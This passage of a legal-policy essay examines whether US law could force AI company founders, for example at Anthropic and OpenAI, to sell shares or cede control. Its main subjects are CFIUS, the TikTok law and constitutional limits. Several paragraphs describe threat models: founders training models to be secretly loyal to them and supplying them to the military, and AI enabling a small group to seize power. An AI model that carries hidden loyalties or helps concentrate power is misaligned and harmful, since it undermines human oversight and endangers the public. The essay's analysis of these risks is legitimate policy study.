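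She could protect herself by filing with CFIUS or becoming a US citizen before the purchase. She could also hire the rival's staff and license its technology instead of buying the company, as larger AI developers have done with start-ups. Such a deal might escape review, but it would be risky if she also took over the rival's customers and brand, or if CFIUS concluded that she had chosen the structure to evade the law.

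### When Chinese investors own a fifth

The fifth founder is a US citizen who owns most of his company, so the investors in China cannot outvote him. The TikTok law could still apply, because those investors together own at least 20 percent of the company, which is the law's threshold. The president would first have to designate the company through the law's general procedure.

The investors could solve the problem by selling a tiny part of their stake, or the company could issue new shares to Americans. If it had 100 shares and the Chinese investors owned 20, a single new share would reduce their stake to 19.8 percent. Either change would work only if the president accepted it as a qualified divestiture.

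The founder would keep his shares, but he could suffer before the investors did. The law works through app stores and hosting companies, so he could lose most of his American users if the investors refused to sell.

Under Section 721 the president could order the investors themselves to sell, but a 20 percent stake is not enough by itself. In one Treasury Department example, a foreign company owns 20 percent but does not have control because it has irrevocably agreed to remain passive. In another, five unrelated foreign investors together own half of an American company. They control it if they have an arrangement to vote together, but not if each acts independently.

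The investors could also come under review for rights that fall well short of control. A board observer seat is enough if the company holds sensitive personal data. The company behind a popular chatbot probably holds enough, because many users tell the chatbot about their health or financial difficulties. If a Chinese investor had such a seat, the president could order the investor to sell its shares, but he would have no basis for ordering the founder to sell.

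### What a sale would take away

Forcing founders to sell their shares would end their control only if that control came from the shares. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta does come from his shares. He owns less than 15 percent of the company but has a majority of the votes, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each and the public's Class A shares carry one. With some exceptions, a Class B share becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells it.

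Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 15 of them, with ten votes each instead of one. He has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64 percent. If he had to sell all 15 shares and each then carried one vote, he would lose control without passing it to the buyer, who would have only 15 percent of the votes. If he had to sell only six, he would keep 90 of 181 votes, slightly less than half. He might remain chief executive, but the other shareholders could then elect directors who would dismiss him.

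Many other founders hold shares like these. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock (*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Anthropic separates votes from ownership even further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned about 2 percent of the company in August 2026, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). When Anthropic listed its shares that November, it gave a company owned by its seven co-founders a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote but no right to profits. Lichtenberg notes that new stock cannot dilute this share, and that founders can keep their say over it even after giving away 98 percent of their ordinary shares.

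An order that made Amodei sell his ordinary shares would therefore hardly affect his influence. He owned about 240 million of them, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. To reduce his voting power, the government would have to remove him from the founders' company, and the other six could still use the Class F share. That share disappears only after the number of remaining founders has stayed below three for 90 days, so to eliminate it the government would have to remove at least five of the seven.

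Even the Class F share does not let the founders choose most of the directors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote elects three of the seven. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. The trust's power has grown since 2023, when it was due to elect only one of five directors at first and a majority later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

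Under ordinary company law, four of Anthropic's seven directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive. Officials who wanted him out would do better to put pressure on directors and trustees than to make him sell shares. The trust had only four trustees when Anthropic listed, and trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so winning over the trustees might not be enough. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Removing the founders would then strengthen the trust, unless the government controlled the trust as well.

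Forcing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to sell shares would have achieved even less. He received none when the company reorganized in October 2025, and his power came from his office and from the support of directors, staff and investors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26 percent of the business after the reorganization and could appoint and remove its directors.

A board can remove a chief executive quickly and without any sale of shares, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. A government that persuaded directors to remove a founder might face the same resistance from employees.

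OpenAI's arrangement may change. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had confidentially filed for a possible share listing in June 2026. Anthropic's founders gained votes when their company listed. OpenAI could give its leaders special shares too, which would make a forced sale matter more.

### Foreign governments as investors

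Foreign governments have put large sums into American AI companies through their investment funds. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that Qatar's sovereign fund increased its investment in Anthropic. In *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts MGX, which also owns part of the TikTok venture, among the main beneficiaries of Anthropic's listing. In 2024, MGX invested in OpenAI and joined funds from Qatar and Oman in financing Elon Musk's xAI.

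The TikTok law does not count these stakes toward its 20 percent limit, because Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates are not among the four adversary countries. Section 721 applies to investors from any foreign country. Investors from certain friendly countries are exempt from some reviews, but those countries were initially Australia, Canada and Britain, so a Gulf fund would not have qualified. CFIUS could therefore review even a small Gulf investment that came with a board seat or access to nonpublic technical information.

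A stake without such rights gives CFIUS much less to review. The regulations exclude holdings of up to 10 percent from the rules on control if the investor is purely passive. A foreign government's interest makes filing mandatory only if the investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a business with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data, and a single foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the investor. A state fund that buys 3 percent of an AI company would not meet this test, although other rules on critical technology might still require it to file.

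Anthropic's share structure also limits what a foreign state could gain by buying its stock. Together, the Class A shares carry 49.9 percent of the general vote. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. A foreign fund could still gain influence through a contract, for instance if Anthropic relied on it for money or data centers, and CFIUS considers contracts when it decides whether a foreign party has control.

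CFIUS may already have reviewed some of these investments without the public knowing, because the law forbids it to disclose filings. If it found a risk, it could ask the president to order the fund to sell its stake. It would have no similar power over the founders' shares, because accepting foreign money did not make the founders foreign persons.

But CFIUS could gain some influence over a founder's company. The regulations count the business that receives an investment as one of the parties to it, and the committee can impose conditions on the parties. It could require an AI company to keep the investor away from its models, have outside auditors check this, or appoint a government-approved security officer. A founder who broke these conditions could expose the company to penalties and a new review.

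These conditions must address a risk that arises from the foreign investment. A demand that an American founder resign would rarely meet that requirement, unless the foreign investor exercised influence through the founder. US Steel accepted a golden share for the government because Nippon Steel wanted to buy the entire company and needed approval. An AI company with a small Gulf investor could more easily refuse such a demand, since it could replace that investor.

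## What a law to remove an American founder would have to satisfy

Neither Section 721 nor the TikTok law ordinarily applies to an American founder with no foreign link, so the government would need a new statute to force him to sell. Congress probably has the power to regulate who owns AI companies, since the Supreme Court let it break up lawful utility groups in *North American Co. v. SEC* and left the taking of private property to lawmakers in *Youngstown*. It is harder to say whether such a statute would violate the founder's constitutional rights.

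No court has ruled on a law like this, and none of the authors discussed below has analyzed one. Applying the precedents to it is therefore partly guesswork. It helps to compare two imaginary statutes:

- The first names one founder. It gives him 180 days to sell his shares in his AI company and bars him from running it.
- The second names nobody. It lets an agency order anyone who controls a leading AI developer to give up control, if the agency finds after a hearing that he has misused the company's systems or prepared to. A court can review the finding.

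| Constitutional limit | Statute naming one founder | General rule applied after a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of attainder | Probably fails, though a bare order to sell might survive | Probably passes, unless it can fit only one person |
| Equal protection | Vulnerable if the company counts as a speaker | Probably passes |
| Due process | No guaranteed hearing | Depends on the evidence and the chance to rebut it |
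| Taking | Payment due if the government takes the shares, uncertain if others buy them | The same |
| Free speech | Motive hard to prove | Motive easier to prove |

### Lovett, Brown and the ban on trial by legislature

In February 1943 Representative Martin Dies, who chaired a House committee on "un-American" activities, named 39 federal employees whose beliefs and associations he thought made them unfit for office. He urged Congress to stop paying them. A subcommittee questioned the accused in secret and did not let their lawyers attend. Neither Congress nor the courts had defined "subversive activity", so the subcommittee wrote its own definition and found Robert Morss Lovett, Goodwin Watson and William Dodd Jr. guilty under it.

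The House then added a clause to a wartime spending bill to end the three men's pay unless the president reappointed them with the Senate's consent. The Senate once voted 69 to 0 against a version of the bill containing the clause, but it later gave way because the government needed the money. President Roosevelt signed the bill for the same reason but called the clause unconstitutional. The agencies kept the men at work, and the men sued for their wages.

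In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a clause that cut off the pay of three named government employees. Congress's lawyer argued that the clause only controlled spending, but the Court found that its real purpose was to bar the men permanently from government jobs because of their supposed political beliefs. A law is a bill of attainder, whatever its form, if it punishes named people or "easily ascertainable members of a group" without a judicial trial. Congress therefore could not solve the problem by describing a founder instead of naming him. A law that left his shares alone but cut off federal money to any company he ran would also risk being a bill of attainder.

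The government would probably say it wanted to prevent harm rather than punish anyone, as it argued in *United States v. Brown* (1965). That case concerned a 1959 law, meant to prevent political strikes, that made it a crime to serve on a labor union's executive board while belonging to the Communist Party or within five years of leaving it. Archie Brown, a San Francisco longshoreman and open Communist, won election to his local's board three years in a row. A jury convicted him, and he received a six-month sentence, although prosecutors never alleged that he had proposed a political strike.

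The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the law was a bill of attainder. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that prison is still a punishment even though society uses it partly to keep criminals from doing more harm. English and early American legislatures had also passed attainders to stop rebellions they feared.

Warren added that Congress could still keep dangerous people out of important positions, as long as it used "rules of general applicability" and let someone else decide who fell under them. Two laws he discussed met this requirement. The Banking Act of 1933 barred people who worked mainly in selling securities from also working for certain banks, because Congress thought the combination would tempt anyone. The Subversive Activities Control Act of 1950 let a board order an organization to register if the board found, after a full hearing, that the organization was controlled by a foreign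 power and worked for the world Communist movement. A court then checked whether most of the evidence supported the finding, and an organization that changed its conduct could ask for relief.

Congress could follow either model. A rule like the one in the Banking Act might forbid anyone from holding more than 20 percent of the votes in a leading AI developer. It would require no accusation or evidence about anyone's character, but harmless founders would also lose control of their companies. A rule like the one in the 1950 act would let them keep control, but someone would have to prove what each founder had done.

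Banking law already contains a milder version of the second model. After a hearing, federal regulators can remove a bank officer whose misconduct harmed or endangered the bank and involved dishonesty or a continuing disregard for its safety. The order also bars the officer from voting for the directors of insured banks, so he can lose his influence without having to sell his shares.

### Why a founder would have a better case than ByteDance

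ByteDance lost its attainder claim partly because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit distinguished companies from "living, breathing human beings". That distinction would help a founder. After the Civil War, the Supreme Court struck down laws that stopped a priest and a lawyer from practicing unless they swore they had not supported the rebellion. A law barring a founder from running his own company would resemble those laws much more than the TikTok law did.

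ByteDance could also end the prohibition at any time by selling TikTok, whereas a founder who sold his shares would still be barred from his company. Congress could weaken this argument by letting him apply for reinstatement, but he would have to persuade officials that he was no longer dangerous, which is harder than finding a buyer.

The two laws would also rest on different judgments. Congress feared what the Chinese government might make ByteDance do, and a new owner would remove that danger whatever anyone thought of ByteDance's managers. A law to remove an American founder would treat the founder as the danger. One of Warren's reasons for accepting the Banking Act was that it condemned no particular person or group, and a statute against a named founder could hardly avoid doing so.

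The government could reasonably answer that a sale is not a confiscation, since the founder would keep the money and could start another company. Naming one person also does not always make a law unconstitutional, as *United States v. Lovett* (Lewis, 2022) notes. This reference article contrasts the Lovett case with a 1977 decision about former President Nixon's records. In the 1977 case, the Supreme Court called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because his papers and tapes needed immediate protection, while those of other recent presidents were already in libraries. The government could likewise argue that only one founder controls a system with some dangerous capability. But the Nixon law gave the government custody of documents and did not force anyone out of his profession.

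The functional test that the D.C. Circuit applied to ByteDance is also easier for the government to satisfy than the approach in *Brown*. A founder would argue that *Brown* is still good law and that it concerned an individual rather than a company.

If Congress only required the founder to sell his stake, the law might survive a court challenge, but he could remain chief executive if the directors supported him. Barring him from office as well would be more effective but more likely to fail in court.

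### The law aimed at Rupert Murdoch

Congress has already tried to force one American, Rupert Murdoch, to sell, through the provision that TikTok cited in its equal-protection claim. Senator Ernest Hollings added it to a 471-page spending bill in December 1987 at Senator Edward Kennedy's urging, and few members of Congress knew it was there. It barred the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from extending "current" temporary exceptions to its newspaper-television rule. Murdoch, who had recently become a US citizen, held the only ones, for New York and Boston.

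The D.C. Circuit struck the provision down in *News America Publishing, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988). The government said Congress wanted to stop temporary exceptions from becoming permanent, but any other publisher could still apply for a new exception that lasted longer than Murdoch's. The judges did not decide whether Congress had meant to punish a critic, though they quoted a later debate in which one senator called Murdoch the "No. 1 dirt bag" among the country's media owners.

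Ten years earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the FCC's general rule against owning both kinds of business. Congress could therefore hold Murdoch to the same limit as everyone else, but it needed a good reason to give him a stricter one. This supports the general statute over the one that names a founder. But if the general statute covered only people who controlled an AI developer worth more than $300 billion on the day it took effect, it might describe one founder as precisely as the 1987 provision described Murdoch. A rule that could also apply to later founders would be safer.

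The ruling is a limited precedent because its stricter test protects publishers and broadcasters. If AI companies do not count as speakers, almost any rational reason for treating one founder differently might be enough to uphold the law.

Murdoch also won too late to keep one of his newspapers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Voids Bill Singling Out Murdoch*, the ruling did not affect his $37 million sale of the *New York Post* to the developer Peter Kalikow, which had closed earlier that month. A founder who sold to meet a deadline could likewise win in court and still not get the company back.

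### What evidence could show that a founder is dangerous

If an agency acted against an American founder, he could expect at least the protections that *Ralls* gives a foreign owner. Congress normally doesn't have to hold a hearing before passing a law, so a founder named in a statute would have to rely mainly on the ban on bills of attainder.

Conduct would be the easiest thing to prove or disprove. Suppose the agency accused a founder of telling engineers to make a model secretly obey him, or of lying to officials about a dangerous test result. The agency could produce emails, code and witnesses. The founder could question the witnesses, offer an innocent explanation and have his own experts examine the model. Most of this evidence would come from the company's files, so the government would have less reason to keep it secret than it has with intelligence about China.

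The agency could also prove how much power a founder has by counting his votes, but that shows only what he could do. Judge Ali accepted this kind of reasoning against Suirui, whose control of Jupiter Systems was itself the risk. If it applied to Americans, every founder with a majority of the votes would automatically count as a danger.

Evidence about character would be the least reliable. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about leaders who are highly manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic, and would like tests that could screen heads of government and chief executives for these traits. But they concede that most present tests are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever person can cheat. They also think the most dangerous people usually avoid diagnosis and may pretend to have the opposite personality.

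If that is right, a founder could not clear his name by passing a test, because a skilled deceiver would pass it too. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking a person's peers and former associates instead. At a hearing, those people might include competitors and dismissed employees, though he could at least challenge their opinions.

Judges might still leave the prediction to officials. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a man who was refused a security clearance, the Supreme Court held that outsiders could not competently second-guess a prediction about how a person would handle secrets. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) suggests that judges might defer in the same way to officials' predictions about a foreign investor's intentions. Deferring to predictions about an American founder would be a larger step, because the founder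 already owns his shares, while nobody has a right to a security clearance.

Congress could make such mistakes less likely by requiring clear and convincing evidence, the standard states must meet before they confine a mentally ill person as dangerous. The Constitution might not require that standard when a person stands to lose only property and a job.

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2024 would also affect an agency hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court held that people have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine them for fraud. A founder could ask for a jury, although an order to give up control is not a fine. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what unclear statutes mean. Judges would therefore decide for themselves what counted as "misuse" of an AI system, though they could still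 respect the agency's judgment about the facts.

A hearing can take months, and a founder who was planning something terrible might act before it ended. The government could first suspend his votes and his access to the company's systems, then hold the hearing soon afterward. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in 1988, when it let regulators suspend an indicted bank president before giving him a hearing. But in that case a grand jury had already found reason to charge him. An official could suspend a founder on suspicion alone, unless Congress required a judge to approve the suspension.

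### Who would pay for the founder's loss

Suppose the founder owns 10 percent of a $300 billion company, a stake worth $30 billion. If he has to sell within 180 days, buyers know he can't wait for a better offer. A 25 percent discount would cost him $7.5 billion.

| How he gives up the shares | He receives | He loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to private buyers under a deadline, at a 25% discount | $22.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
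| Sale by a trustee over several years, at a 5% discount | $28.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Purchase by the government at full value | $30 billion | Nothing, in money |

In a sale to private buyers, the $7.5 billion goes to the buyers, and the government acquires nothing. The founder would have difficulty recovering it. He could not easily claim a per se taking, since he would still have three-quarters of his money. When a taking is not per se, courts weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably expect, and the nature of the government's action. Landowners have often received nothing under this test after losing a much larger share of their property's value.

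The founder could reply that ordinary regulation leaves property with its owner, whereas this law would make him hand it to somebody else. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that making raisin growers give up part of their crop was a taking, even though they might get some of the proceeds. The government would say that the founder chooses his buyer and keeps the whole price. *North American* would help the government only partly, because the Court there relied on safeguards that spared investors from dumping their shares for cash. A trustee who could wait for good offers would provide a similar safeguard, but the shares might then stay unsold for longer, and the statute would have to suspend the founder's votes until they were sold.

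If the government took the shares itself, it would clearly owe compensation. The usual measure is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, without any discount caused by the deadline. If the shares were worth $30 billion by that measure and the government paid only $22.5 billion, the founder could sue for the other $7.5 billion. He would not normally be paid for losing the chance to run his company. He and the government could also disagree about the value of his votes, since many founders' shares lose their extra votes when sold.

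The founder may lose more than the discount. Suppose investors think the company needs him, and news of the law reduces its value from $300 billion to $240 billion. His 10 percent stake falls from $30 billion to $24 billion, and a 25 percent discount leaves him with $18 billion, a total loss of $12 billion. The other shareholders lose $54 billion on paper and would probably receive no compensation. The company's value could instead rise if investors had seen the founder as a risk.

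Paying full value for the shares would make the law easier to defend, but Congress would have to appropriate $30 billion. The government would then own a tenth of a company it also regulates, unless it resold the shares.

### Retaliation and the status of AI models as speech

A government may not remove a founder because he criticized it, but he would have to prove that the criticism was the reason. The two courts in the Anthropic cases disagreed on that point.

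The general statute is safer for the government under the attainder clause, but it gives a founder more to use in a retaliation claim. Judges are reluctant to investigate why Congress passed a law, as Murdoch's case showed, but an agency acting under the general statute has to give reasons and keep a record. A founder could compare his treatment with that of other founders and point to what officials had said about him. The agency could still win by showing that it would have made the same order even if he had kept quiet.

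Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social network expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are also expression. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of a Character.AI chatbot as protected speech. Neither ruling decided whether training a model, or controlling the company that trains it, is speech.

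If models are speech, a founder would resemble a newspaper publisher, and the test a court applied would depend heavily on the government's reason for removing him. A fear that he will make a chatbot favor one political party concerns what the chatbot says, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. A fear that he will use a model to break into military computers does not concern anyone's opinions, so the government might only have to pass the easier test that the Supreme Court used for TikTok. Congress would be wise to limit the statute to dangers of the second kind. If models are not speech, the founder would still have the right to criticize the government himself, but the company's products would give him no extra protection.

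### The case for such a power

Althaus and Baumann argue that a malevolent leader would be especially dangerous with highly advanced AI. He might take more risks while developing it, ignore signs that it was going wrong, and threaten his rivals instead of bargaining with them. At worst, a dictator with such technology might rule permanently. They admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to many of the broader dangers the paper lists is fairly weak, and that a leader's personality is hard to separate from the politics and ideology of his time.

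Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, raise a related worry that does not depend on diagnosing anyone. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and enough refusals can stop a coup. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, a few people who controlled the systems could seize power without their cooperation. The head of an AI company might also train models to be secretly loyal to him and then supply them to the armed forces.

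Althaus and Baumann mainly want to keep malevolent people from reaching powerful positions, while the Forethought researchers put more emphasis on rules for how AI systems may be used and on oversight by several institutions. Neither group proposes making founders sell, but their concerns could support a forced sale as a last resort, since a founder with a majority of the votes can replace most directors who oppose him, and a prosecutor needs evidence of a crime. The president can remove a foreign owner for what he "might" do, so it can seem odd that the government would have to wait much longer to act against an American with the same control over the same system.

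### The case against it

The same fears are also reasons to oppose the power. Althaus and Baumann's main examples of malevolent leaders are heads of government, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A president like that, who would already command an army, could use the law to remove a founder who refused to help him. The Forethought researchers worry about heads of state as well as company executives. They expect AI to concentrate power gradually too, for instance by increasing economic inequality, and removing one founder would do little to prevent that.

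Recent events make the risk to critics seem less remote. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* (2026) treats Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat against Anthropic as a threat to seize its technology because Anthropic would not permit certain uses. It argues that scientists and companies work with the government because they presume they are "working for the good guys", and that expropriation would destroy this trust. "Appropriate" goes too far, since Hegseth never threatened to take Anthropic's shares. But he might have been tempted to use the general statute if it had existed in February 2026.

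Eichensehr and Hwang see a more systematic reason for concern in what they call "national security creep," the expansion of security reviews of cross-border investment into more and more deals. Because Congress never defined "national security" in Section 721, officials have a lot of room to widen its meaning. Congress has also been a weak check because members of both parties have pressed the executive to do more, especially about China.

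They describe three ways judges might respond. Judges could defer to each new security claim as they did to the old ones, or become more skeptical of all such claims. They could also keep deferring on traditional subjects such as terrorism while examining economic claims more closely. Courts have shown some signs of resistance. Two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Luokung, won preliminary injunctions against their inclusion on a Defense Department list that barred Americans from investing in them, and President Biden left both off his revised list.

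Eichensehr and Hwang write about international deals, so their account may not carry over fully to American founders. A prominent American would probably have allies in Congress, which Chinese companies mostly lack. That could lead lawmakers to watch the agency more closely. It could also lead each party to use the power against founders who support the other.

The power is easiest to justify against a founder who has done something specific that a court can establish, such as secretly building loyalty to himself into a model sold to the military. Even then, a judge could first suspend the founder's voting rights or appoint a receiver, and order a sale only if the founder might otherwise regain control. Extending the power to founders who merely seem to have a dangerous character would add little safety, because the available tests miss the people who matter most. It would also make critics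 much easier to remove.
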